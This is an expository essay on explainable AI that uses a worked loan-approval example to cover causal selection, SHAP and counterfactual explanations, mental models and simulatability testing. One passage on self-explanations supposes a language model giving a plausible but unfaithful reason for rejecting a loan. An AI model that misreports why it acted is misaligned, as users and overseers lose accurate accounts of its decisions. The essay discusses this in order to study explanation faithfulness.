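# What explanations do for users of AI systems: narrowing causes and building mental models

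## What explanations of AI systems are for

An explanation of an AI system is information that helps a person understand why the system produced a certain output, or how it arrives at its outputs in general. The person may be a doctor using a diagnostic aid, a bank customer who was refused a loan, or an engineer looking for a fault. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, design such explanations and study how people use them. The field first became active with expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and revived in the 2010s. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the revival to ethical concerns and a lack of trust, which had kept people from using many AI applications. He surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences because he thought most researchers in the field were relying on their own intuition about what makes an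 explanation good.

*Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) draws on earlier research to describe two ways explanations help people learn. A user can simplify an observation by narrowing it to a small set of causes. A user can also generalise from observations to a conceptual model, then use that model to predict and control what happens later. Researchers also call this a mental model, meaning a person's general picture of how a system behaves, which may be rough or wrong. Control covers getting a wanted output, correcting the system and catching its errors.

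Users have no questions about most outputs. According to Wang and colleagues, people want an explanation when something differs from what they expected, or when they are watching for an important or costly event, as a nurse might watch for signs of shock. Miller adds that what counts as unexpected depends on the person's point of view. A loan refusal that baffles the applicant may be routine for the loan officer, who has no reason to ask about it.

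Wang and colleagues list other uses for explanations, including debugging, better decisions and a suitable level of trust, and Miller mentions persuasion and assigning blame. Persuasion can conflict with the other uses. Miller points out that a designer who wants users to trust a system might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. A user who accepted the convincing explanation would believe the wrong cause, and would probably have a worse mental model than before.

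### A loan system as an example

Suppose a loan system approves an applicant only if the applicant has a steady income and a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot. Of all applicants, 90% have a steady income and 10% have a guarantor. If the two are unrelated, then 9 applicants in 100 have both and get the loan. Another 81 have only the income, 1 has only the guarantor, and 9 have neither.

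Suppose an AI system approves a loan applicant who has an income and a guarantor, and would have refused her if she had lacked either. A full account of the approval includes both. A loan officer would more likely mention only the guarantor, since nearly every applicant has an income. Choosing to mention one or a few of the many causes that contributed to an event is called causal selection.

The short answer is true and easy to understand, but it could mislead a listener. Someone who concludes that a guarantor is enough will wrongly expect the system to approve the 1 applicant in 100 who has a guarantor and no income. They will predict the other 99 decisions correctly. (Had the officer mentioned only the income, the listener would be wrong about 81.) A well-chosen cause can therefore help a user predict most decisions, as long as the mix of applicants stays the same. If the bank began to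 lend to students whose parents stand as guarantors, the income requirement left out of the answer would matter much more.

### Where the two functions come from

Wang and colleagues say in one paragraph that explanations help users narrow down causes and build mental models, and they credit the substance of this claim to Miller. Miller's review calls learning the primary function of explanation, but it does not pair narrowing causes with building mental models. That pairing is largely Wang and colleagues' own, and the works they cite support some parts of it better than others.

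Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo for the idea that explanations filter the causes of an observation. But the filter that Lombrozo (2006) describes in *The structure and function of explanations* is a "filter on the causal beliefs brought to bear on a given inference", so it narrows the beliefs a person brings to a problem. The difference matters in practice. A loan applicant who already believes that banks care only about income will filter with that belief, and Lombrozo warns that explanations people generate from false beliefs can perpetuate the error. Another passage of her review better supports the idea of narrowing causes. A person who explains a forest fire mentions the lightning but not the oxygen that the fire also needed. Miller also counts selection among his main findings. He reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and settle on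 one or two causes.

The idea of a model for prediction and control goes back to Fritz Heider, a social psychologist whose main book appeared in 1958. Lombrozo (2011), in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, quotes his illustration. If Heider finds sand on his desk, he wants to know how it got there, because he can have a stable environment and a chance of controlling it only if he traces this small event to some underlying one. Wang and colleagues report their source accurately on this point. Heider's main subject, though, was how people understand other people. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, an article about his book, quotes him on the "naive psychology" from which people build their picture of the social environment. Applying the idea to software requires a further assumption. Miller finds some support for it in de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people ascribe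 human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect the kind of explanation they expect for human behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also equate the goal of prediction with simulatability, a term from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (not the philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller often cites). The two ideas match only loosely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan rule easily meets this definition, but a large neural network doesn't, and Lipton insists that very deep decision trees and linear models with a great many inputs don't either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the word this way, and caps the depth of its decision trees for that reason.

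Lipton's definition of simulatability concerns the size and form of a model. Wang and colleagues are concerned with how well a user can predict a system's outputs, by whatever method, and this is the sense of simulatability relevant to mental models. A user may predict well without following any of the system's calculations. People predict one another this way all the time, although, as Lipton remarks, humans have none of the kinds of transparency he defines.

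### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Wang and colleagues used a method named SHAP when they built a diagnostic tool for intensive care. Applied to the loan system, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, SHAP starts from the average output over all applicants, 0.09, and divides the distance to the actual output among the features. It adds the features one at a time, records how far each moves the expected output, and averages over the possible orders. For the approved applicant the arithmetic runs as follows:

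- Income first: the expected output rises from 0.09 to 0.10, and the guarantor then takes it to 1.
- Guarantor first: it rises from 0.09 to 0.90, and the income supplies the remaining 0.10.

The guarantor's score is the average of 0.90 and 0.81, or 0.855. Income's score is the average of 0.01 and 0.10, or 0.055. Users who look only for the longest bar in the chart will find the same cause the loan officer mentioned, but they will be wrong if they conclude from the short bar that income hardly matters, since there is no loan without income. Miller would call the chart causal attribution rather than a full explanation, because it lists causes and leaves lay users to work out which one answers their question.

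A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a loan applicant who has an income but no guarantor learns that she would have got the loan with a guarantor. Wang and colleagues favour this form because it presents fewer factors and can give users a greater sense of control. The actual control it gives depends on the case. An applicant who lacks both an income and a guarantor needs to be told about both, because neither alone would get her the loan.

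Rules link a condition to an output. For example, "Approve the loan if the applicant has a steady income and a guarantor, otherwise refuse" covers every applicant. "No guarantor, no loan" is shorter, but it only determines the outcome for the 90 in 100 applicants who have no guarantor.

Explanation by example compares one case with others. In Lipton's example, a model classes a tumour as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours. The bank could show a refused applicant the file of someone with a similar income who got the loan. She would then have to work out which differences between the two files had affected the decision.

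A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. (Psychologists use the same word for a learner's habit of explaining material to herself.) Lipton discussed a forerunner, a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and another described the strategy in words. The second model learned to imitate explanations from human players, so its sentences could sound plausible without describing how the first model decided. Such explanations may lack faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects what drove the system's output. For example, a language model that handled loan applications might write that it rejected an applicant because of unsteady income when the actual reason was the lack of a guarantor.

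Explanations also differ in how much of the system they cover. The full loan rule describes the whole system, whereas the SHAP scores above describe one approval. When a system is complicated, people can often explain only single predictions. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence its classification. Moving one pixel may produce a very different map. Explaining one prediction is enough to narrow down its causes. But a mental model has to cover cases the user has not seen, so a user who sees only explanations of single predictions must generalise from them. Lombrozo's account of the forest fire gives some reason to think that people can. Blaming the lightning assumes that lightning can start fires, so even an explanation of one event involves a general pattern.

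### Causes of an output and causes in the world

All of these explanations concern what made the system produce its output. They do not establish what causes events outside it, though readers can easily confuse the two. For example, *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, a handout on the work of Wang and colleagues, reproduces a screen from their tool with feature attributions and counterfactual rules for one patient. It describes the screen as linking the prediction of shock to low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure. That may be exactly right about the model, but whether the same two readings explain the patient's condition is a medical question.

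Lipton describes a case in which a faithful explanation of a model's output could have misled a hospital about the disease. Caruana and colleagues had a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" was a faithful explanation of the output. But a hospital that concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk, and gave asthmatic patients less urgent care, would have removed the treatment that kept them alive.

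The gap also means that a user may have control over only the model's output. In Lipton's example of credit scoring, a borrower can improve her debt ratio, and with it her score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, but this does nothing for her ability to repay. In the loan example, too, finding a guarantor changes the decision but not the applicant's own finances. Catching errors requires still more of a user. To see that the pneumonia model was dangerous, a doctor had to know that asthma lowered the prediction, and know enough medicine to find that absurd.

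### What would count as evidence

Lombrozo's 2011 paper argues that explanations are valuable because they contribute to prediction and control, even if they feel like ends in themselves, and concludes that their value should show in measurable effects on behaviour. Some philosophers instead value explanations for their own sake. Michael Strevens, whom Lombrozo quotes, finds the intrinsic value of science in explanation and treats prediction and control as merely useful. If the same held for users of AI systems, asking them whether they feel that they understand might be enough. But the two functions Wang and colleagues describe are practical, so a feeling of understanding cannot confirm that explanations serve them.

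Evidence that explanations narrow causes would show that they help users find the causes that mattered with less effort. An experimenter could give people loan files with twenty facts in each, of which the system uses two, and record which facts they pick out and how long they take. Speed alone is weak evidence, because an explanation that pointed to the wrong fact would save just as much time. The experimenter therefore has to know the true causes, which is easy with an invented rule and hard with a large neural network. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), a review of psychological research, found that children and adults favour explanations that are simple and broad. Simple explanations cite few causes, which fits narrowing, and broad ones cover many cases, which fits building mental models. But people can like an explanation that doesn't help them, so their preferences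 don't show that it works.

Testing whether explanations help users build mental models would require users to predict or control cases they have not seen. A researcher can ask what the output will be for a new input, ask how the output would change if the input changed, or have the user advise a refused applicant on what to do next. How much the researcher learns depends on which cases are chosen. On a random sample of loan applicants, a person who says "refused" every time scores 91%, and a person who believes that only the guarantor matters scores 99%. Applicants with a guarantor and no income are rare, but the researcher must include them to distinguish this second person from someone who knows the whole rule. The study also needs a comparison group that receives no explanations, since people can learn a good deal just by watching what a system does.

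Users can't be expected to gain a complete picture of an AI system from an explanation. Keil (2006) observes in *Explanation and Understanding* that explanations are always incomplete, often dramatically so among laypeople. A user with an incomplete mental model may still predict the system's behavior well in the cases that come up at work, and a test built from those cases can measure whether an explanation has improved those predictions.

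## Theories of how a few causes are picked out of many

Explanations always leave out some causes, so a theory of explanation has to account for which ones people keep. Germund Hesslow took up this question in a 1988 chapter, *The Problem of Causal Selection*. Knowing how something happened does not settle what to call its cause. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, point out that someone could know exactly how a forest fire started and still have no view on whether the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. Likewise, a loan officer who knows the bank's rule and that an applicant has both an income and a guarantor still has to decide which of the two to mention.

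Many philosophers doubted that anyone could give a principled theory of how people pick a few causes out of many. Franklin-Hall writes in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* that most have followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that any answer must be pragmatic, meaning that it must refer to the interests of the people talking. David Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination" and left it out of his theory of causation. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, thinks Lewis exaggerated. Experiments have found regular patterns in what people select, and many of the patterns make sense given what people want the information for. Woodward agrees with Lewis that the factors people pass over are also causes in one sense of the word. For example, a loan officer who mentions only the guarantor is not denying that the income mattered.

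### Contrast between fact and foil

Miller reports that when people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative they have in mind the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken. An applicant who asks "Why did I get the loan?" might mean "rather than a refusal", "rather than a larger loan", or "when my sister didn't".

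In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a test for a good answer, which he called the difference condition. An explanation of why the fact occurred rather than the foil must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the case where the foil did not occur. Suppose the sister has a guarantor but no steady income. The applicant's steady income then explains why the bank treated the two differently. The applicant's guarantor also helped cause the approval, but can't explain the difference because the sister has one too. If the sister had a steady income but no guarantor, the right answer would be the guarantor, even though the approval and the bank's rule would be the same.

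Contrast does not always narrow the causes to one. If the sister lacked both, there would be two differences to report. Real applicants also differ in many ways that the bank ignores, so the person explaining must know which differences affect the decision. If the question doesn't include a foil, the person answering has to supply one.

### Abnormality

One natural foil is the normal case. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people compare an event with what normally happens and pick out the abnormal condition. This would explain why the loan officer mentions the guarantor and not the income.

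Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, use a broader idea of what is normal. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule about what people ought to do. On their theory, both kinds of norm affect which alternatives seem relevant to people, who then judge causes by thinking through those alternatives. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe an experiment on rule-breaking. In the story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though professors typically take them too. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later she has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. They were less inclined to say so in a version where professors also typically took pens but were allowed to.

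In another experiment that Icard and colleagues report, participants learned that the assistants never took pens and the professors always did. Most still regarded the professor as the cause, so the rule influenced them more than how often each group took pens. People might react to an AI system in the same way. If a loan system used applicants' postcodes against the bank's policy, a person explaining a decision would probably mention the postcode even if it was an ordinary one.

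Hitchcock and Knobe also suggest that this habit is useful because it directs attention to suitable targets for intervention. The receptionist would do better to stop the professors than the assistants. Most refused loan applicants lack only a guarantor, so talking about guarantors is useful to them. Woodward finds that the intervention theory fits much of the evidence, but he adds that people do not always select the causes they should if they want to intervene well.

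### Relevance to the listener

The loan officer might also skip the income because the applicant already knows she needs one. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, held that people in conversation expect each other to say as much as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they have reason to believe, stay relevant, and be clear. Hilton applied these maxims to explanation. In his conversational model, an explanation answers someone's question, and a good one fills the gap in that person's knowledge. The officer should therefore mention the income to a student who believes her guarantor is enough.

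To choose a relevant cause, an explainer needs some idea of what the listener believes. Miller describes explanations as presented relative to what the explainer thinks the listener believes. A loan officer can form an idea of an applicant's beliefs during a conversation, but a program that prints the same chart for everyone relies on its designer's guess about what users know.

Relevance and abnormality often lead to the same choice, since people usually know what is normal. Some researchers have therefore proposed that abnormality affects causal judgments only through the conventions of conversation. Icard and colleagues tested this idea and a rival formal theory of their own.

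### Two measures of causal strength

Icard and colleagues start from two questions about a cause. Would the effect have failed to occur without it, if everything else had stayed as it was? That is necessity. Would the cause still have brought about the effect if the other conditions had been different? That is sufficiency. They suggest that people imagine alternative versions of an event, sometimes with the cause and sometimes without it. Versions without the cause test necessity, and versions with it test sufficiency. The more normal the cause, the more often people imagine it present. This gives the formula

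strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

where P is the probability of imagining each version. It reflects both how common something is and whether it conforms to the rules, but for the loan system the base rates will do.

The bank requires both an income and a guarantor, so for an approved applicant each feature has a necessity of 1. The guarantor is sufficient if the applicant also has an income, which 0.9 of applicants do. The income is sufficient only if the applicant also has a guarantor, which 0.1 of applicants do.

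- Guarantor: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Income: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Now suppose the bank had accepted either feature alone. Each feature's necessity is then 0, because this applicant also had the other one, and its sufficiency is 1. Each cause's strength therefore equals its base rate, which is 0.1 for the guarantor and 0.9 for the income. So the more common cause is stronger under this OR rule, whereas the rarer one is stronger under an AND rule.

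The OR result was new, and Icard and colleagues ran two experiments to check it. In one story, a motion detector went off when Billy and Suzy were both in a room. In another version, it went off when at least one of them was. Billy either had permission to be there or didn't. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. Across four such stories, when the outcome required both people, the average rating was 5.61 if Billy broke a rule and 3.37 if he didn't. When one person was enough, it was 3.25 if he broke a rule and 4.18 if he didn't. A second experiment replaced broken and kept rules with rare and common events, and the ratings shifted in the same directions.

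Blame doesn't easily explain these results, because participants rated Billy as less of a cause when he misbehaved in the OR stories. Icard and colleagues argue that conversational conventions don't predict the reversal either. Relevance may still affect which causes people mention, because the participants were only rating a sentence that somebody else had written. Someone who judges the guarantor to be the stronger cause might mention the income to a person who needs to know about it.

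The formula also applies to refusals. An applicant with neither an income nor a guarantor would have been refused for either reason alone, so her refusal has an OR structure. The missing guarantor scores 0.9 and the missing income 0.1. If people always named the abnormal condition, they would name the missing income. *Normal Causes for Normal Effects*, a 2017 article, argues that abnormality-based accounts systematically fail to predict ordinary judgments, and defends the idea that causes and effects correspond in normality. Refusal is the normal outcome at this bank and lacking a guarantor is normal too, so here the correspondence idea and the formula both favor the missing guarantor.

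*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) develops another way to build normality into a theory of causation. A measure from Quillien and Lucas competes directly with the one from Icard and colleagues. Quillien and Lucas also think that people imagine alternatives, but they propose that people then judge how strongly the cause and the effect go together across those alternatives. In simple cases, this strength is the correlation between cause and effect. If the alternatives follow the base rates, the guarantor scores 0.94 and the income 0.10 under the AND rule, and the scores swap under the OR rule.

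Quillien and Lucas add that people favour alternatives close to what actually happened. In their model, each feature keeps its actual value with probability *s*, and otherwise takes a value drawn at its base rate. Their experiments were best fitted by *s* = 0.73. With that value, the scores for the approved applicant under the AND rule become 0.95 and 0.28, and the guarantor still has the higher score.

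The two measures can rank causes differently in more complicated systems. In one of Quillien and Lucas's experiments, a player drew a ball from each of four urns and won by getting at least three coloured balls. Two of the urns had 1 coloured ball in 10, and the other two had 9 in 10. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. If the imagined alternatives follow the base rates, each rare draw has a correlation of 0.62 with winning and each likely draw 0.13. The formula from Icard and colleagues gives 0.08 and 0.15, which is the opposite order. The 37 participants rated the rare draws higher, at 6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale.

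In a larger experiment, a player drew one ball from each of three urns, with chances of 5%, 50% and 95% of getting a coloured ball, and needed two coloured balls to win. People rated the 50% draw highest, as the correlation measure predicts. The 5% draw usually fails and the 95% draw usually succeeds, so the 50% draw usually decides the game. When the player missed the 95% draw but won with the other two, people rated the 5% draw highest, which supports the idea that people imagine alternatives close to what actually happened.

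These experiments favour the correlation measure, although both measures fitted the nine earlier studies that Quillien and Lucas reanalysed. Most work on this topic uses two causes and one effect. AI systems usually have many more inputs, and several combinations of them are often enough to produce the same output. The two measures can disagree in such cases.

### What a listener can infer from the choice

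If people select causes in this way, a listener can learn about the system from which cause they choose. For example, she may know the base rates and that an applicant had both features, but not whether the bank requires both (the AND rule) or accepts either (the OR rule). She then hears that the applicant got the loan because of the guarantor. The guarantor is the stronger cause under the AND rule but the weaker one under the OR rule, so she can infer that the bank probably requires both, even though nobody has mentioned income.

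Her confidence should depend on how consistently the officer selects causes. If he always names the stronger cause, she can be certain of the rule. If he names each cause in proportion to its score from Icard and colleagues' formula, he will mention the guarantor 84% of the time under the AND rule and 10% of the time under the OR rule. If she began with even odds and hears him mention the guarantor, she should be about 89% confident in the AND rule. So narrowing the causes of one decision can improve her mental model of the whole system.

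To make this inference, she needs a good deal of background knowledge, including that income is a candidate cause. The base rates must also differ, because two equally common causes get the same score under either rule. She must also know what question the officer was answering. If an applicant asks why she got the loan when her sister, who has a guarantor, didn't, the officer will say "your income". Someone who overheard only the answer might take it as a sign of the OR rule. Experiments by Kirfel and colleagues test whether people infer causal structure from the cause a speaker names.

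The causes people pick can also change when base rates change. If the bank's customers became mostly students, of whom 90% had guarantors and 10% had incomes, the AND scores would swap, and people would start to explain the same kind of approval by the income instead of the guarantor. A user who heard both explanations a year apart could easily think the bank had changed its rule.

### Keeping the largest scores

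Software commonly shortens a feature attribution by keeping the features with the largest scores. For the approved applicant under the AND rule, the guarantor has a far larger SHAP score than income, so a one-feature list would show the guarantor. This matches the cause people select because, when the bank requires both features, the rarer one changes the expected output more.

This agreement does not hold under the OR rule. The average output is 0.91, since 91 applicants in 100 have at least one of the two features. Whichever feature SHAP adds first raises the expected output from 0.91 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets 0.045 when averaged over both orders. The two would tie whatever their base rates were.

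| Rule | Measure | Guarantor | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Causal strength | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| AND | Correlation | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| AND | SHAP | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| OR | Causal strength | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| OR | Correlation | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| OR | SHAP | 0.045 | 0.045 |

A program that had to show one feature would need an arbitrary way to break the tie, such as the order of the columns in its data. If it showed the guarantor, a user who read the list as she would a person's answer would wrongly infer the AND rule.

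The factor with the largest score may also be the wrong answer to a contrastive question. The applicant whose sister has a guarantor but no income needs to hear about the income, but under the AND rule the chart puts the guarantor first. A designer can fix this by having SHAP start from the sister instead of the average applicant. The income then scores 1 and the guarantor 0. The program would still have to find out which comparison the user had in mind.

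Rules about what ought to happen are harder to accommodate, because SHAP scores depend on the system's outputs and on how common the features are, not on what the bank permits. If the system used an applicant's postcode against the bank's rules, but the effect was small, the postcode would rank low on the chart and might drop off a short list, although a person would probably point it out first.

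### When a short list hides a cause

A short list of causes may leave out some that users need. An applicant with neither an income nor a guarantor needs to know that both counted against her, but someone who picked causes as the formula predicts would tell her only about the missing guarantor.

One reply is that she can ask more questions, such as whether a guarantor would be enough. Miller treats explanation as a transfer of knowledge within a conversation or interaction, so a short answer can be followed by others. But the short answer gives her no reason to suspect that a guarantor wouldn't be enough, so asking more questions works best for users who already know that something is missing.

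A better reply is to choose causes according to what the user is trying to do. Woodward notes that thinking about the goals of selecting causes can suggest better ways to select them, and a designer is free to adopt these. This applicant wants the loan, so the explanation would list both missing features. The list is still short and leaves out everything about her application that doesn't matter.

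A short list of causes is not enough for some purposes. For example, an auditor checking whether a loan system uses any forbidden information has to know every feature that affects the decisions, including those with very small effects.

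## Theories of the user's mental model, and what simulatability measures

A person who has heard why one applicant got a loan may want to predict what will happen to the next one, and for that she needs a mental model of the loan system. The psychologist Kenneth Craik, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), called the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought. In one of his examples, engineers designing a bridge can allow a sufficient margin of safety beforehand, instead of building haphazardly and waiting to see whether the bridge collapses.

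Craik believed that the mind anticipates events with "small-scale models" of reality. According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory that grew out of this idea, the structure of a mental model corresponds to the structure of what it represents, like an architect's model of a building. This is why people can use mental models to make predictions. An architect can remove a wall from a cardboard model to see which rooms that would join, and the answer holds for the real building because its rooms have the same layout. Similarly, someone who believes that the bank requires both an income and a guarantor can imagine an applicant without a guarantor and predict that the bank will refuse them.

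Craik still thought that people reasoned by verbal rules, and other cognitive scientists assumed that they reasoned by the laws of logic. In his 1983 book *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird argued instead that people reason by manipulating mental models.

Donald Norman wrote about people's mental models of machines in the same year. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) summarises his observations that mental models are often incomplete and unstable, have unclear boundaries, and tend towards simple rules. An applicant might remember the guarantor and forget the income, or blame the loan system for a delay that the bank's website caused.

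Researchers who study AI systems took the term "mental model" from psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, write that people construct mental models by interacting with a system, and that prior knowledge and expectations shape these models. They complain that researchers often use the term interchangeably with others, such as "folk theories", which are people's informal beliefs about a system and can include guesses about what the company behind it is trying to achieve.

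### What a system does and how it works

A functional mental model covers what a system can do and how to use it, while a structural one covers how and why the system works. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* also calls these models shallow and deep. A shallow model is often all a user needs. For example, people can understand a refrigerator's controls without knowing exactly how the refrigeration cycle works (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026, *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*).

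Suppose the bank replaced its loan rule with a neural network that made the same decision about every applicant. A user who imagined a clerk ticking two boxes would still predict every decision correctly, despite being wrong about how the system worked. Popowski and colleagues make a similar point about language models. Most people could probably predict whether a large language model would class a given post as political, even though the model has hundreds of billions of parameters and works nothing like a brain, because they and the model apply much the same concept of politics. A system that is complex to compute can therefore be simple to think about. The reverse also happens, for example when a short formula uses convoluted features.

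*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines a mental model as a mathematical function that maps every possible input to the output the user expects, or to a special value if the user cannot tell. The user who imagines a clerk and an engineer who has studied the network therefore have the same mental model if they expect the same decisions. The definition suits experiments, which can record what people expect, but it describes only functional models.

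Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, put more weight on how the system works. They define a mental model as a user's abstraction of the mechanisms they think a system uses. They consider it vital that this model match how the system actually works, because users base their predictions and decisions on it. Knowing how the system works does become useful when conditions change. If the bank began to take applicants paid in a foreign currency, the user who imagined a clerk would expect the clerk to tick the income box as usual. Someone who knew that a neural network made the decisions, and that its training data included no such applicants, would be less sure.

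Some gaps in a functional model also stay hidden until they do harm. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files to leave out of a project's version history, and who may therefore inadvertently send sensitive data to another company. Someone with this false belief could still predict very well what code the agent will write.

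### Two meanings of simulatability

Lipton noticed that his definition of simulatability, that a person can work through a model's whole calculation, could mean two things, because the size of a model can differ greatly from the work needed for one prediction. For example, a decision tree might put ten yes-or-no questions to each applicant, with each answer determining the next question. The whole tree may contain 1,023 questions, so a person could easily trace one applicant's path but could hardly keep the whole tree in mind.

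*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no specific protocol existed for measuring simulatability. It used a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and took the share of correct answers as a measure of the formula's simulatability.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. This is the sense that matters for mental models. A language model that sorts political posts does not meet Lipton's definition at all, but it could be highly simulatable in this sense. From here on, simulatability means how well people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

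### Forward and counterfactual tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests. In forward simulation, a participant receives an input and an explanation, and predicts the system's output. The prediction is correct if it matches what the system outputs, even if the system was wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the participant receives an input, the output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the system to give a different output. For example, a participant might read that the bank refused an applicant with an income, and have to work out that she needed a guarantor.

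*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) uses a test close to the original counterfactual one. Its questionnaire shows participants a short sequence of student actions and the label a neural network gave it. Participants then choose from a list the change that would alter the label, such as adding a certain feature to the second action.

Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and had participants predict the new output, which was easier to do on a large scale than collecting participants' own edits. This is now a common form of counterfactual simulation. Their forward test had four steps:

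1. Participants studied 16 examples with the system's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In both, participants saw an input, the correct answer, the system's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. In the second round they also saw an explanation of the original output. In both tests, the result of interest is the simulatability gain:

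simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Hase and Bansal go a little too far in attributing any improvement to the explanations alone, because participants also saw the same material a second time, and some may have improved through practice. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much practice helps.

Researchers now use the same design for language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a model answers a question about a passage, and the predictor predicts how the model will answer a different question about the same passage. The predictor does this first without an explanation of the original answer, then with one. *ConSim* (2025) describes a forward test that can begin with an explanation of the whole system, before the predictor sees any examples. Its predictor can be a person or a language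 model.

The gain depends heavily on which cases the experimenter chooses. For three beliefs about the loan system, the table compares accuracy on a random sample of applicants with accuracy on a test in which the four combinations of income and guarantor are equally common.

| What the person believes | Random sample | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses everyone | 91% | 75% |
| A guarantor is enough | 99% | 75% |
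| The bank requires both | 100% | 100% |

An explanation that moved someone from the first belief to the second would have a gain of 8 percentage points on the random sample and 0 on the equal mix. The random sample shows how much the explanation would help with the bank's current customers, while the equal mix shows whether the person has learned the rule.

Results also depend on whether participants may decline to answer. The explanation "the bank approves anyone whose file is identical to this one" would never mislead a user but would hardly ever apply, so participants who could skip the other cases might score 100%. Hase and Bansal made participants predict every output so that such narrow explanations would gain no advantage.

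### High scores without a mental model

Many systems perform tasks that people can do themselves, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A participant can predict the system's output by giving the true answer. If the system is right about 90% of reviews, a participant who ignores the explanations and always gives the true answer will score 90%. If half the reviews in the test are ones the system got wrong, the same participant will score 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

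This shortcut can also create a false gain. Suppose a participant judges 80% of the reviews correctly and makes mistakes independently of the system's. The participant and the system will agree on 74% of the reviews, because both are right about 72% and both are wrong about 2%. If explanations that highlight the most informative words then help the participant judge every review correctly, agreement rises 16 points to 90%, even though the participant has only learned to read reviews better and still can't tell when the system will fail. On a test where half the items are system errors, agreement would be 50% both before and after.

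Hase and Bansal balanced their tests in this way and checked that participants understood this. A balanced test shows whether people can tell when the system will go wrong, which users need to do if they want to catch its errors, but it doesn't show how well they would predict the system in everyday use, where errors are rarer.

An explanation can also give the output away, which researchers call leakage. In the forward test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, participants see an explanation of the output they have to predict. If the explanations are like "approved because she has a guarantor", participants can score 100% without learning how the system would decide on other applicants. Feature attributions can leak too. Hase and Bansal note that LIME, which approximates a complex model near one input with a simple linear one, displays the predicted probability. They avoided leakage by explaining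 one set of examples and testing people on another.

In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, the participant already knows the original output, so an explanation that repeats it reveals nothing new. But participants could copy that output as their answer for the edited input. If 80% of the edits left the output unchanged, copying would score 80%, so Hase and Bansal chose edits that left it unchanged half the time.

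An explanation that leaks the answer can still be good. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. People naturally mention the thing they are explaining. For example, "The bank refused you because you have no guarantor" is useful even though it leaks the decision. Hase and colleagues therefore kept the leaking explanations and scored them separately from the others.

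### Whether predicting amounts to understanding

Hase and Bansal consider simulatability especially useful because it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. An experimenter can't observe understanding directly, but can easily compare a person's prediction with the model's output. Controlling a system's output also seems to require predicting it. For example, an applicant deciding whether to look for a guarantor has to predict what the system will do if she finds one.

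Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat prediction as only one of the abilities that make up understanding. They group these abilities into six clusters, which for the loan system would look like this:

- Recognising: knowing that an output of 0 means a refusal.
- Assessing: judging whether a refusal is unreasonable.
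- Predicting: anticipating the decision about a new applicant.
- Intervening: changing an application, or the system itself, to reach a goal.
- Explaining: saying what caused a decision, or how the system works.
- Designing: specifying the parts of such a system and how they fit together.

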